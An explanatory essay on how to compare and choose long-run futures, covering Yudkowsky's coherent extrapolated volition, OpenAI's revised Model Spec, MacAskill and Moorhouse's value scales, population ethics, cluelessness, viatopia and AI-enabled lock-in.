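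The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and are clear and predictable. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards a particular future. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

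Where humanity's wishes depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI leaves the options open and waits. If the estimates become too chaotic, it sets the question aside and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down safely. It also replaces itself or shuts down if it finds that people wouldn't want their extrapolated wishes to govern them.

Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point. The AI's main task would be to find out what procedure humanity would want instead, and then switch to it. He soon worried that his rules about agreement could make a flawed starting procedure too hard to replace, so he suggested leaving most of them for a later system to adopt. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, he recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

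### Whose wishes count

The programmers would have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would begin with every person alive today and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. This would give people a lot of power over anyone they might exclude, including digital minds.

Infants pose another difficulty because their parents want them to grow into adults, but a six-month-old has no such wish. If the AI extrapolated each infant's wishes separately, it might turn them into what Yudkowsky calls "super-infants". He therefore prefers a procedure that combines everyone's wishes, so that other people's hopes for the infants count too.

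But a majority could use a combined procedure against a minority. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. That majority might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since it would lose nothing by it. It might even vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure. He considers this a real possibility.

He still refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure. He expects that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong, and he thinks programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He also rejects giving everyone separate control from the start, because a collective procedure could later choose that arrangement, whereas separate individuals might be unable to return to a collective one.

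Caution about rights makes sense for many questions, but some are less uncertain than others. A ban on torturing conscious beings is much less likely to be a mistake than most rules a programmer might write. Leaving it out would also endanger possible victims far more than including it would endanger anyone else.

Changing how the AI combines people's wishes can create new problems. In a later version of the proposal, delegates representing the extrapolated people would negotiate with one another. This would give extra influence to anyone who wants to hurt others for its own sake, presumably because everyone else would concede a lot to prevent the harm. Nobody noticed this flaw for years, although it could have made a successful AI project very dangerous. Different starting procedures might also settle on different final ones, each best by its own standards, so programmers can't avoid influencing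 the result even if they hand the decision to humanity.

### Checking the result

People can't check the AI's answer by working it out themselves, because they would need to know more and think faster than they do. They can test the AI on short-distance cases such as Fred's boxes, where someone can look inside and confirm the answer. But an AI could pass these tests and still be wrong about what humanity would want after centuries of moral growth.

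Yudkowsky suggests that it may be necessary to appoint a "Last Judge", somebody tolerant and open-minded who looks at the predicted future and answers only yes or no. He recognises that the judge could block a good future, because a really good future would probably shock us, just as much of the year 2000 would shock an American from 1800. Many Americans of that time would have been horrified by interracial marriage, for example.

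The judge could also make the opposite mistake and approve a siren world. This is less of a danger if the AI produces one future without trying to win approval, because then nothing has selected that future for its ability to impress. The danger grows if the programmers keep changing the procedure until the judge approves. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts but warns against sixteen, comparing repeated attempts to gerrymandering. The table of a million futures gives another reason for a limit, since the more futures the judge rejects, the more likely it is that the eventual approval is a mistake.

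### OpenAI's move from rules to principles

AI companies already have to decide how much to spell out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its October 2025 version combined rules against harm with default behaviours, some of which users and developers could change. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

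A passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warns that a model following instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated. It also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

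Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives another example from the new document, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model helps someone compare job offers. It can assume they still want the predictable hours they once mentioned, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

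In Yudkowsky's terms, OpenAI's document asks its models to extrapolate only a short distance and then check with the user. Yudkowsky puts a similar limit on people helping a friend. He thinks they should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering. Coherent extrapolated volition would give an AI far more freedom to act on its predictions.

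According to the document, models should also control the side effects of their actions and tell users about them. This is a way to deal with the features a goal leaves open without having to list them all. A model that follows this guidance should hesitate before changing something the user didn't mention, but it still has to work out which changes the user would care about, since almost any action has countless effects.

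The new document moves only partly from rules to principles. Mowshowitz finds it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions and almost the same system for deciding whose instructions take priority. He notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples are too simple to teach a model how to handle hard cases. If a model needs good examples to apply a principle, people still have to specify much of the detail.

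Principles also give more influence to whoever interprets them. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model rank four answers to each question according to the Model Spec, the company's stated principles, and compared the rankings with people's preferences. The company warned that the rankings would depend partly on which model it used, because the document is "inherently underspecified". A new model could therefore behave differently from an old one even if the document stayed the same. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully follow the document and that the company is exploring new ways to train them.

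Even a model that followed OpenAI's Model Spec perfectly wouldn't be aiming at any particular long-run future. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. This makes a model less likely to impose its idea of a good world on everyone, but it doesn't prevent people from using obedient models to compete until they reach a world that none of them would have chosen.

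## How can very different futures be compared?

Because a scenario covers many possible futures, some of them perhaps far better than others, it is hard to say which of two scenarios is better. Suppose that scenario A covers some worlds worth 90 and others worth 10, on whatever scale people choose, and that every world in scenario B is worth 50. If p is the probability that A would turn out to be one of its better worlds, then:

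average value of A = 90p + 10(1 − p)

A is better than B only if p is more than one half. For example, A might be "One AI governs the Earth, and nobody has to work", which would be true under either a kind ruler or a cruel one. The description doesn't indicate which is more likely.

People may only be able to say that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A is then worth between 34 and 66 on average, so it could be better or worse than B, which is worth 50. Adding detail to a scenario helps only if it separates the good worlds from the bad ones. Specifying that people can vote the AI out of office might raise p a lot, but specifying that its servers are in Iceland would not. People also tend to picture a scenario as a single story, which means they set p at 0 or 1 without noticing.

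### Reactions to described utopias

The quickest way to compare two futures is to read a description of each and notice which one appeals more. Utopias do badly on this test. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, because they lack conflict and challenge. They also tend to sound homogeneous, because the writer has to describe a particular way of life and readers imagine everyone living it, and alien, because people are uncomfortable with anything very different from what they know.

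These reactions partly reflect the writing, since even an accurate account of a happy family's ordinary day would be dull to read. Discomfort with strangeness also partly reflects what the reader is used to. But a reaction can also point to something the writer left out. Readers who object to the bracelets in Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship have found an aim that the AI's other achievements don't satisfy. One way to tell whether the problem is in the future itself or only in how readers respond to the description is to remove the bracelets, or add more variety and struggle, and see whether readers still object.

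Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a bias that works in the opposite direction. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they got a certain job or house. When they get it, they adjust their expectations and find that plenty is still missing. For the same reason, a utopia slightly beyond our reach may seem close to the best possible future. Asking the people who live there wouldn't show how good it is, since an advanced civilization could engineer its members to be satisfied with mediocre lives.

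### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures by asking which gambles would be as good as they are. Extinction in the near term counts as 0. The best feasible future counts as 1 and, as in MacAskill's model of survival and flourishing, is better than all but one in 10,000 of the futures that might happen. The value of any other future F is the probability p at which these two prospects are equally good:

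a guarantee of F = a chance p of the best feasible future, and otherwise extinction

A future that scores above 0.5 counts as "mostly great", and one above 0.9 counts as a "eutopia". The scale measures only how good the prospects are, so someone could rate a gamble above a guarantee and still think it wrong to risk everybody's life on it.

The main test case in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether this would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit their intuitions strongly favour the common-sense utopia, but conclude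 that these intuitions are mistaken. This means the common-sense utopia would be worth less than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best-case future is 1.

One argument is that serious moral errors are easy to miss. Many past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of farm animals in misery. A rich and contented civilization could make errors of the same kind, and it might have no safe choice. For example, treating digital minds as property may wrong most of its population, but giving them all the vote may soon let them control everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

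### Multiplying the factors

One such error could ruin a future if its value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the single low score brings the product down to about 0.02. Even if a future scores 0.8 on each of ten factors, the product is only about 0.11.

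They also imagine that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average value is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. A future at the 99.99th percentile, which they usually treat as the best feasible one, would score about 0.64. Only about 0.6% of futures would be at least half as good as that.

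A lot depends on whether the factors multiply. Size and quality plausibly do, since a civilization that fills a galaxy achieves nothing if the lives in it are worthless. It is less clear that happiness and variety do. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the life of someone with good health, friends and money but severe depression may be closer to a typical life than to the best one. That seems right, but a typical life is still far from worthless, so the example supports a large penalty for one bad score but not necessarily a product close to zero.

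The factors may also not be independent. Suppose there are two, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they are independent, the average product is 0.25, but if they always match, it is 0.5. Wise institutions might get many things right together, which would make great futures more common than the model implies.

The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one where people spread suffering wild animals across the universe. This is a serious omission from the model, because when the quality of life is negative, a larger civilization is worse. The scale itself does allow negative values. MacAskill explains that the series focuses on improving good futures, and he accepts that preventing astronomical suffering might be the top priority, depending on people's values.

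Carl Shulman raised another problem in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary. If value depends on very many factors, fixing one still leaves most of the others wrong. If a hundred factors are each at 0.8 and are multiplied together, the future is worth about 2 parts in 10 billion of the maximum, and perfecting one factor raises this only to about 2.5. Shulman concludes that far more is at stake in worlds where most things go right anyway. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors, and that if there are only about five, people could make a large difference, especially by improving several at once.

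### What a small percentage means

An "expected value of 1%" means 1% of the value of the best feasible future, as Forethought explained when a reader of its newsletter asked. Moorhouse has accepted that such percentages can make a world sound miserable. But even in a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best, the joy would be real and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far.

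A future's percentage can also change even if the future itself stays the same. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, that discovery cut the percentage for a perfect civilization on Earth by a factor of over a billion, without making the civilization any less happy. The scale is therefore useful for comparing futures but a bad way to judge whether one is worth having.

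The end points are somewhat arbitrary too. One commenter asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. If some of those are vastly better than the rest, a future that scores 1 could still fall far short of what is possible. Another comment pointed out that extinction could be violent or could follow a million pleasant years, so it doesn't have a single value. MacAskill agreed that the definition should have specified extinction in the near term, and that an exact zero would need a very specific outcome.

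### Moral views and the size of the target

The second argument that great futures are rare starts from moral theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and "fussy" if it counts only a few. They assume that nobody makes a serious effort to bring about the best outcome, because whether people would make one is a separate question.

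| Moral view | What a mostly great future requires |
| --- | --- |
| Value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources | People use most of the reachable universe in very nearly the best way |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | In practice, the same |
| Humanity's contribution has a low upper limit, with good and bad counted separately | Almost nothing bad happens anywhere |
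| Humanity's contribution has a low upper limit, with the bad subtracted from the good first | Good outweighs bad by a modest amount |

On the first view, even a perfect civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Filling them all could still fall far short, since some uses of matter may produce far more value than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has designed yet, but the range of intensity among those minds could be much wider.

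Even if value has an upper limit, the value humanity adds could still grow roughly in proportion to the resources it uses. This would happen if the limit applies to the whole universe and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilizations. Humanity's contribution would then be a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range the curve relating value to resources is almost straight. This kind of limit would therefore do little to make the target bigger, unlike one that a civilization could get close to without using everything.

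To avoid this, the limit has to apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose the limit is 1, one star system of common-sense utopia is worth 0.6, and an equally bad system is worth -0.6. Suppose also that a civilization fills 10^22 star systems, all but one of them happy. If people count good and bad separately, the happy systems are worth almost 1 and the terrible one takes away 0.6, so the total is about 0.4 and that single system keeps the future from being mostly great.

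If people instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one terrible star system hardly matters, and this view is easygoing. But it has a strange consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale-tipping". If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to make the whole no better than extinction, adding a single happy star system would make it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction, because if there is no limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

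Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that easygoing views are probably wrong. But fussy views have implications that are just as hard to accept. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this looks fanatical. Someone who finds this implication harder to believe than scale-tipping has little reason to give up an easygoing view.

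### Ten billion people or a trillion

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about how to compare populations of different sizes. For example, one future might have ten billion people living extremely good lives, while another has a trillion people living moderately good ones.

| | Small future | Vast future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Lifetime wellbeing of each person | 90 | 30 |
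| Total wellbeing | 900 billion | 30 trillion |
| Total above a critical level of 20 | 700 billion | 10 trillion |
| Total above a critical level of 40 | 500 billion | −10 trillion |

On the total view, the best population is the one with the most total wellbeing, so the vast future is about 33 times as good as the small one. Someone who cares only about average wellbeing would choose the small future. On critical-level views, the value of a life is its wellbeing minus some positive critical level, so a life below that level makes the world worse. The vast future is still better if the critical level is 20, but at 40 it is worse than having no people at all, even though everyone in it is glad to be alive. The ranking changes at a level of about 29.4, and nobody knows how to measure wellbeing that precisely.

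Variable-value views combine the total and the average. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, one reader suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of the number of people that grows more and more slowly. MacAskill recognised this as similar to a proposal by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. A simple version is:

value = average wellbeing × n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of people, and k determines how soon extra people stop adding much. If k is ten billion, the small future scores 45 and the vast one about 30. If k is a trillion, the small future scores about 0.9 and the vast one 15. This view avoids scale-tipping, but it implies that whether a new colony makes things better can depend on how many people live in galaxies the colony will never contact. MacAskill also thinks the view would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

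The table assumes that people agree on what wellbeing is. Suppose the trillion are digital minds in constant mild bliss, with no friends and nothing to learn. For a hedonist, who thinks only conscious experience matters, their wellbeing could still be 30. For someone who thinks knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, it might be close to 0. Length of life matters too. Thirty short-lived minds with a lifetime wellbeing of 1 each have the same total as one person at 30, but their value is negative on any critical-level view with a level above 1.

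The trillion might also be copies of one another. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a future of varied good lives with one in which the same number of people all live the same excellent life. It reports that MacAskill has become troubled by the implication that, if only total wellbeing matters, the future of copies would be better. The article assumes that most people would overwhelmingly prefer variety. If they're right, comparing only totals leaves out part of what makes a future good.

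### Futures that nobody can rank

Perhaps the two futures are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, even a slight improvement to one would make it the better of the two. But someone who couldn't choose between them probably still couldn't if everyone in the small future got one extra happy afternoon.

The improved small future is still better than the original one, so people can rank some futures even if others are incomparable. They can reject any future that is clearly worse than another available one, but they may be left with several they can't rank. They also can't place every future on a scale from 0 to 1, because that requires any two prospects to be comparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave out views on which some futures are incomparable, and call the assumption that every pair is comparable "very substantive".

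A common objection is that incomparability lets people make themselves worse off. Someone with the improved small future might swap it for the vast one, since neither is better, and then swap the vast one for the original small future for the same reason. They have lost an afternoon of happiness for everybody and gained nothing. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) replies that this argument depends on the doubtful principle that people should make each choice as if their earlier choices had never happened. Someone who remembers having had the improved future can refuse the last swap.

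### Ranking under moral uncertainty

A person who can't decide between moral theories could still try to rank futures by giving each theory a probability and averaging. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this method to three versions of utilitarianism, giving each a probability of one third.

| | Value has no limits | Value has upper and lower limits | Value has only an upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
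| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia averages about 0.53 across the three theories. A cautious policy gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. Averaged over the three theories, the cautious policy scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333.

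But the table assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every theory, and no one has to accept that. Each additional amount of suffering is plausibly as bad on the theory with no limits as on the one with only an upper limit. If so, the worst future should have the same score on both. Making that score −10,000 in the first column means multiplying the whole column by 10,000, which also raises the best future's score there to 10,000. The ambitious policy then wins easily, with a score of about 1,667 against about 167 for the cautious one. Under a third method, which gives each theory's scores the same variance, the two policies score almost the same.

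Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that fix the best or worst feasible future at the same value on every theory. When astronomers found in the 1920s that the universe was bigger than they had thought, anyone using such a method would have had to cut the weight of the theory that puts no limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively prefer methods that give this theory more weight when all the options are better than extinction, but they draw no firm conclusion. People who average over moral theories can therefore rank futures, but their ranking depends on an exchange rate between the theories that is as controversial as the theories themselves.

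### Effects that people can't foresee

Even someone with a complete ranking of futures has to choose between actions, and each action changes the chances of countless futures. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple and complex sources of cluelessness about which action would have better consequences.

In a simple case, the unknown effects give no reason to favour either action. If you leave home a minute later, you slightly change the traffic, which affects who meets whom and which children are born. One of them might become a tyrant. But leaving a minute earlier might lead to a tyrant just as easily, so the two possibilities cancel out and you can decide on other grounds. Greaves defends this kind of reasoning against the philosopher James Lenman.

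In a complex case, people have specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, AI negotiating tools might help rival states make peace, but they might also help conspirators organise a coup. These possibilities involve different people and mechanisms, so we have no reason to think they exactly cancel out. The comparison resembles the one between A and B when p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

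*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Abandoning consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine which actions are right, wouldn't solve the problem. As Greaves points out in lecture slides, every plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

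Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes the problem more severe. People haven't thought of some possible outcomes at all, and they understand others, such as "AI takes over", too vaguely to evaluate precisely. The argument concerns impartial reasons, which give equal weight to everyone's interests wherever and whenever they live, and it has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for impartial reasons, people need grounds to expect that they would judge its total consequences better if they could add them all up.
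2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds.
3. Their understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

It follows that nobody has, on balance, an impartial reason to prefer one action over another. People still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

DiGiovanni argues that the unknown consequences wouldn't stay in exact balance, as they do in Greaves's simple cases, because discovering one new possibility ought to change what people expect of those they haven't discovered. People who try to improve the long-run future have also repeatedly found considerations that made a good plan look harmful, and they will probably find more.

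DiGiovanni would compare two actions using every set of numbers that people could reasonably defend, and prefer one only if it comes out ahead every time. Some comparisons are still possible in principle. Suppose A+ is the same as A except that every world in it is worth one point more. If p is between 0.3 and 0.7, A is worth 34 to 66 and A+ is worth 35 to 67. The ranges overlap almost completely, but A+ is better whatever p is. DiGiovanni thinks real actions are never related so neatly, because each might also have effects that nobody has imagined.

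Ngo objects that people also face unknown possibilities in everyday decisions, and nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that the two cases differ in degree. In everyday life, people understand how their actions work and have often succeeded in similar situations, but they have neither advantage when they try to affect a civilization run by superintelligence. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, because the argument needs the third premise to hold for every pair of actions. That premise is easier to believe about two AI safety research programmes than about preventing a nuclear war and starting one.

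The Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for the best criticisms attracted 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this isn't an independent verdict.

Toby Crisford's entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, gives the practical reply that if the argument is right, people have no good reason to choose any action over another, so they may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni had already answered that they could act on their other reasons instead. Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* compares people to a computer that hasn't finished a calculation. They may already have the relevant facts, and when they hear a new argument, they learn the result of a step they hadn't yet carried out. That makes it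 more reasonable to act on a provisional estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is any good.

Elliott Thornley won first prize by showing that DiGiovanni's own way of comparing actions can justify some preferences.

| | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action X | 10 | 0 |
| Action Y | 0 | 10 |
| Action Z | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between X and Y | 5 | 5 |

Neither X nor Y can be called better than Z, because each does worse than Z in one of the models. But tossing a coin between X and Y has a higher expected score than Z in both models, so people should prefer the coin toss to Z. They could then rule out actions like Z and choose one that is best in at least one model. Jesse Clifton, another judge, objected that such an action might look terrible in a different model. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company could be best on one set of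 assumptions and very harmful on another. Clifton also doubted that people could tell which real actions are like Z.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees. Under DiGiovanni's rule, one dissenting model out of thousands is enough to make two actions incomparable. One of Vinding's suggestions is to divide the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If p in scenario A were between 0.4 and 0.8, A would be worth 42 to 74, with a midpoint of 58 and a half-width of 16. B is always worth 50, so the result is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5 in favour of A. Adding one model would usually change this figure only slightly, unless the model was extreme. Clifton's main concern was that nobody knows where the ranges begin and end. If the range for p were 0.3 to 0.7 instead, the result would be zero.

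The other second-place essay, by a writer using the name Impartial Partially, defends a form of "bracketing", or setting aside the effects that people are clueless about. The writer would consider each person separately and prefer an action that is better for someone and worse for nobody, leaving out anyone whose gain or loss is too uncertain to judge. DiGiovanni liked the method but doubted that it would settle many real choices. Donating to a malaria charity, for example, seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. The method would also do little to help compare the small future with the vast one, because hardly anyone would exist in both.

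## Should we choose a destination or keep options open?

People who can't rank the futures they might aim for could postpone the choice and first try to reach a position from which someone can choose well. William MacAskill calls such a position viatopia. Others would choose an ideal now, and some think nobody should plan that far ahead.

### Six answers

The oldest approach is to work out what the ideal society would be and aim for it, as Plato did in the *Republic*. In his January 2026 essay on viatopia, published by Forethought, MacAskill objects that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would be like, and their descendants have found them obviously wrong. He expects any utopia we design today to look abhorrent later.

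The philosopher Karl Popper drew a different lesson from failed utopias. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he recommended "piecemeal" reform, finding the worst existing problems and fixing them one at a time. People can agree that hunger is bad without agreeing on a perfect society, and they can see whether a small reform has worked and reverse it if it hasn't. The futurist Kevin Kelly similarly proposes "protopia", a world that gets slightly better each year. MacAskill sees a lot to like in this approach but thinks it will fail during the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together. Someone who only wants to fix urgent problems can't easily say whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. But Popper's followers also have reason to worry about irreversible choices, because his method works only if people can correct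 their mistakes.

MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who doesn't know what career to pursue. He suggests that some things help a society whatever its goals, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add conditions that help people choose a direction, such as debates in which better arguments tend to win. The list is provisional, and some items are less neutral than they look. Scientific knowledge, for example, also helps anyone who wants to seize power.

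The long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted, is one version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what is valuable, and only then attempt anything as permanent as settling the galaxy. Ord suggests this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) proposes a framework in which people form communities, each pursuing its own ideal, and nobody may force an ideal on anyone else. A community can have strict rules as long as its members may leave. Nozick thought people were too different, and too ignorant of what would suit them, for anyone to design a single best society, so it would work better to let them try many communities and leave the bad ones. Much of the liberal pluralism among the five clusters of hopeful visions comes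 from this framework. It is less useful for decisions that affect everyone at once, such as how to divide the galaxies, because no community can try out a division and then reverse it.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, don't choose between ideals. They ask how people's existing aims should change if superintelligence is coming. Let X be the emphasis that someone now wants governments to put on an aim such as economic equality, and let Y stand for the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. Then:

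emphasis under superintelligence = f_Y(X)

The simplest version of f adds the same amount to everyone's X. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow at every point. The points here are political positions, and the arrows show which way people who hold them should move. For example, superintelligence might make it easy to build a device that could destroy humanity, so people with almost any politics should put more emphasis than usual on global cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues exclude aims that nobody would want everyone to adopt. For instance, two rivals might each have more reason than usual to attack the other, but neither would want everyone to attack more.

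People can agree on how superintelligence should change a government's priorities and still disagree about policy. Suppose one party would give equality an emphasis of 2 out of 10 and another would give it 7, and both accept that superintelligence should add 1. They now want 3 and 8, so if the government's current emphasis is 5, one still wants to lower it and the other still wants to raise it. The approach therefore works best for aims that nearly everyone thinks governments neglect.

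The six approaches would probably lead to different decisions about whether digital minds should have the vote.

| Approach | Likely decision |
| --- | --- |
| Aim for an ideal | Work out whether digital minds would vote in a perfect society, and put the answer in the constitution |
| Piecemeal reform | Stop any mistreatment that people can already see, and extend the vote if that would solve a definite problem |
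| Viatopia | Protect digital minds under a temporary arrangement that lets neither side shut the other out |
| Long reflection | Restrict the mass copying of minds, and settle the question only after much more thought |
| Nozick's framework | Let each community decide, and let its members leave |
| Vector field | Ask how much more weight each party should give the question if digital minds could soon outnumber humans |

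### End states and processes

People who aim for an ideal specify the end state they want society to reach, whereas Nozick specifies a process for making choices and accepts whatever results from it.

He explains the difference with a basketball player. Imagine that everyone has exactly the share of money that you consider ideal. A million people then each pay Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, making him $250,000 richer. The shares no longer match your ideal, although everybody spent their money freely. To preserve the ideal, someone would have to keep stopping people from doing what they want, and would have to do so for millions of years if the ideal had to last that long.

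But a process can also lead somewhere terrible through steps that all look acceptable. If people can sell their votes, one buyer could end up with all of them through voluntary sales. Preventing this would require a rule about the result, such as a limit of one vote per person. Most proposals combine rules about results with rules about process. MacAskill's list for viatopia includes both conditions that society should reach, such as abundance, and ways of making decisions. Even coherent extrapolated volition, which leaves almost everything to a procedure, needs somebody to decide at the start whose wishes count.

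### The case for waiting

Suppose people have to choose between destinations A and B. One is worth 100 and the other 10, and they think there is a 60% chance that A is the better one. If they commit to A now, the expected value is:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64

If they wait until they are 90% likely to choose correctly, it is:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91

They should therefore wait, unless there is more than about a 30% chance that a catastrophe destroys everything in the meantime. But if they could easily move from B to A later, they would lose little by choosing now. The case for waiting depends on people being likely to make mistakes about values and on some of those mistakes being permanent. The record of past utopias supports the first claim, but the second is harder to support from history because hardly anything people have built has lasted.

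### How AI could make choices permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events other than human extinction, such as one country coming to dominate the world, could also have lasting effects. He is responding to people who think that the effects of everything we do, short of causing extinction, will eventually fade. He doubts that extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies our part of the universe.

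MacAskill borrows a broad definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). A feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

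Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions based on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill describes how this might work. Suppose the rulers of a dominant country want their constitution to last forever. They train an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. They build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AI about unclear cases. They store copies of the AI in many places so no disaster can destroy them all. As the copies in use learn and change, the rulers reload the original to check that the copies still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

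Until now, death has limited how long anyone could hold power. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers have also been unable to choose what the next generation will believe. If they could design most new minds, they wouldn't need a secret police, because their citizens would sincerely support them. People might also make their own beliefs permanent, for example to prove their loyalty to a religion or a party.

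Inventions and foreign rivals have also brought down old regimes. At technological maturity there would be almost nothing left to invent, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Several independent powers could also last indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this may be the case for star systems, so whoever first received them could keep them. They might be divided up surprisingly early, because the Sun probably gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach.

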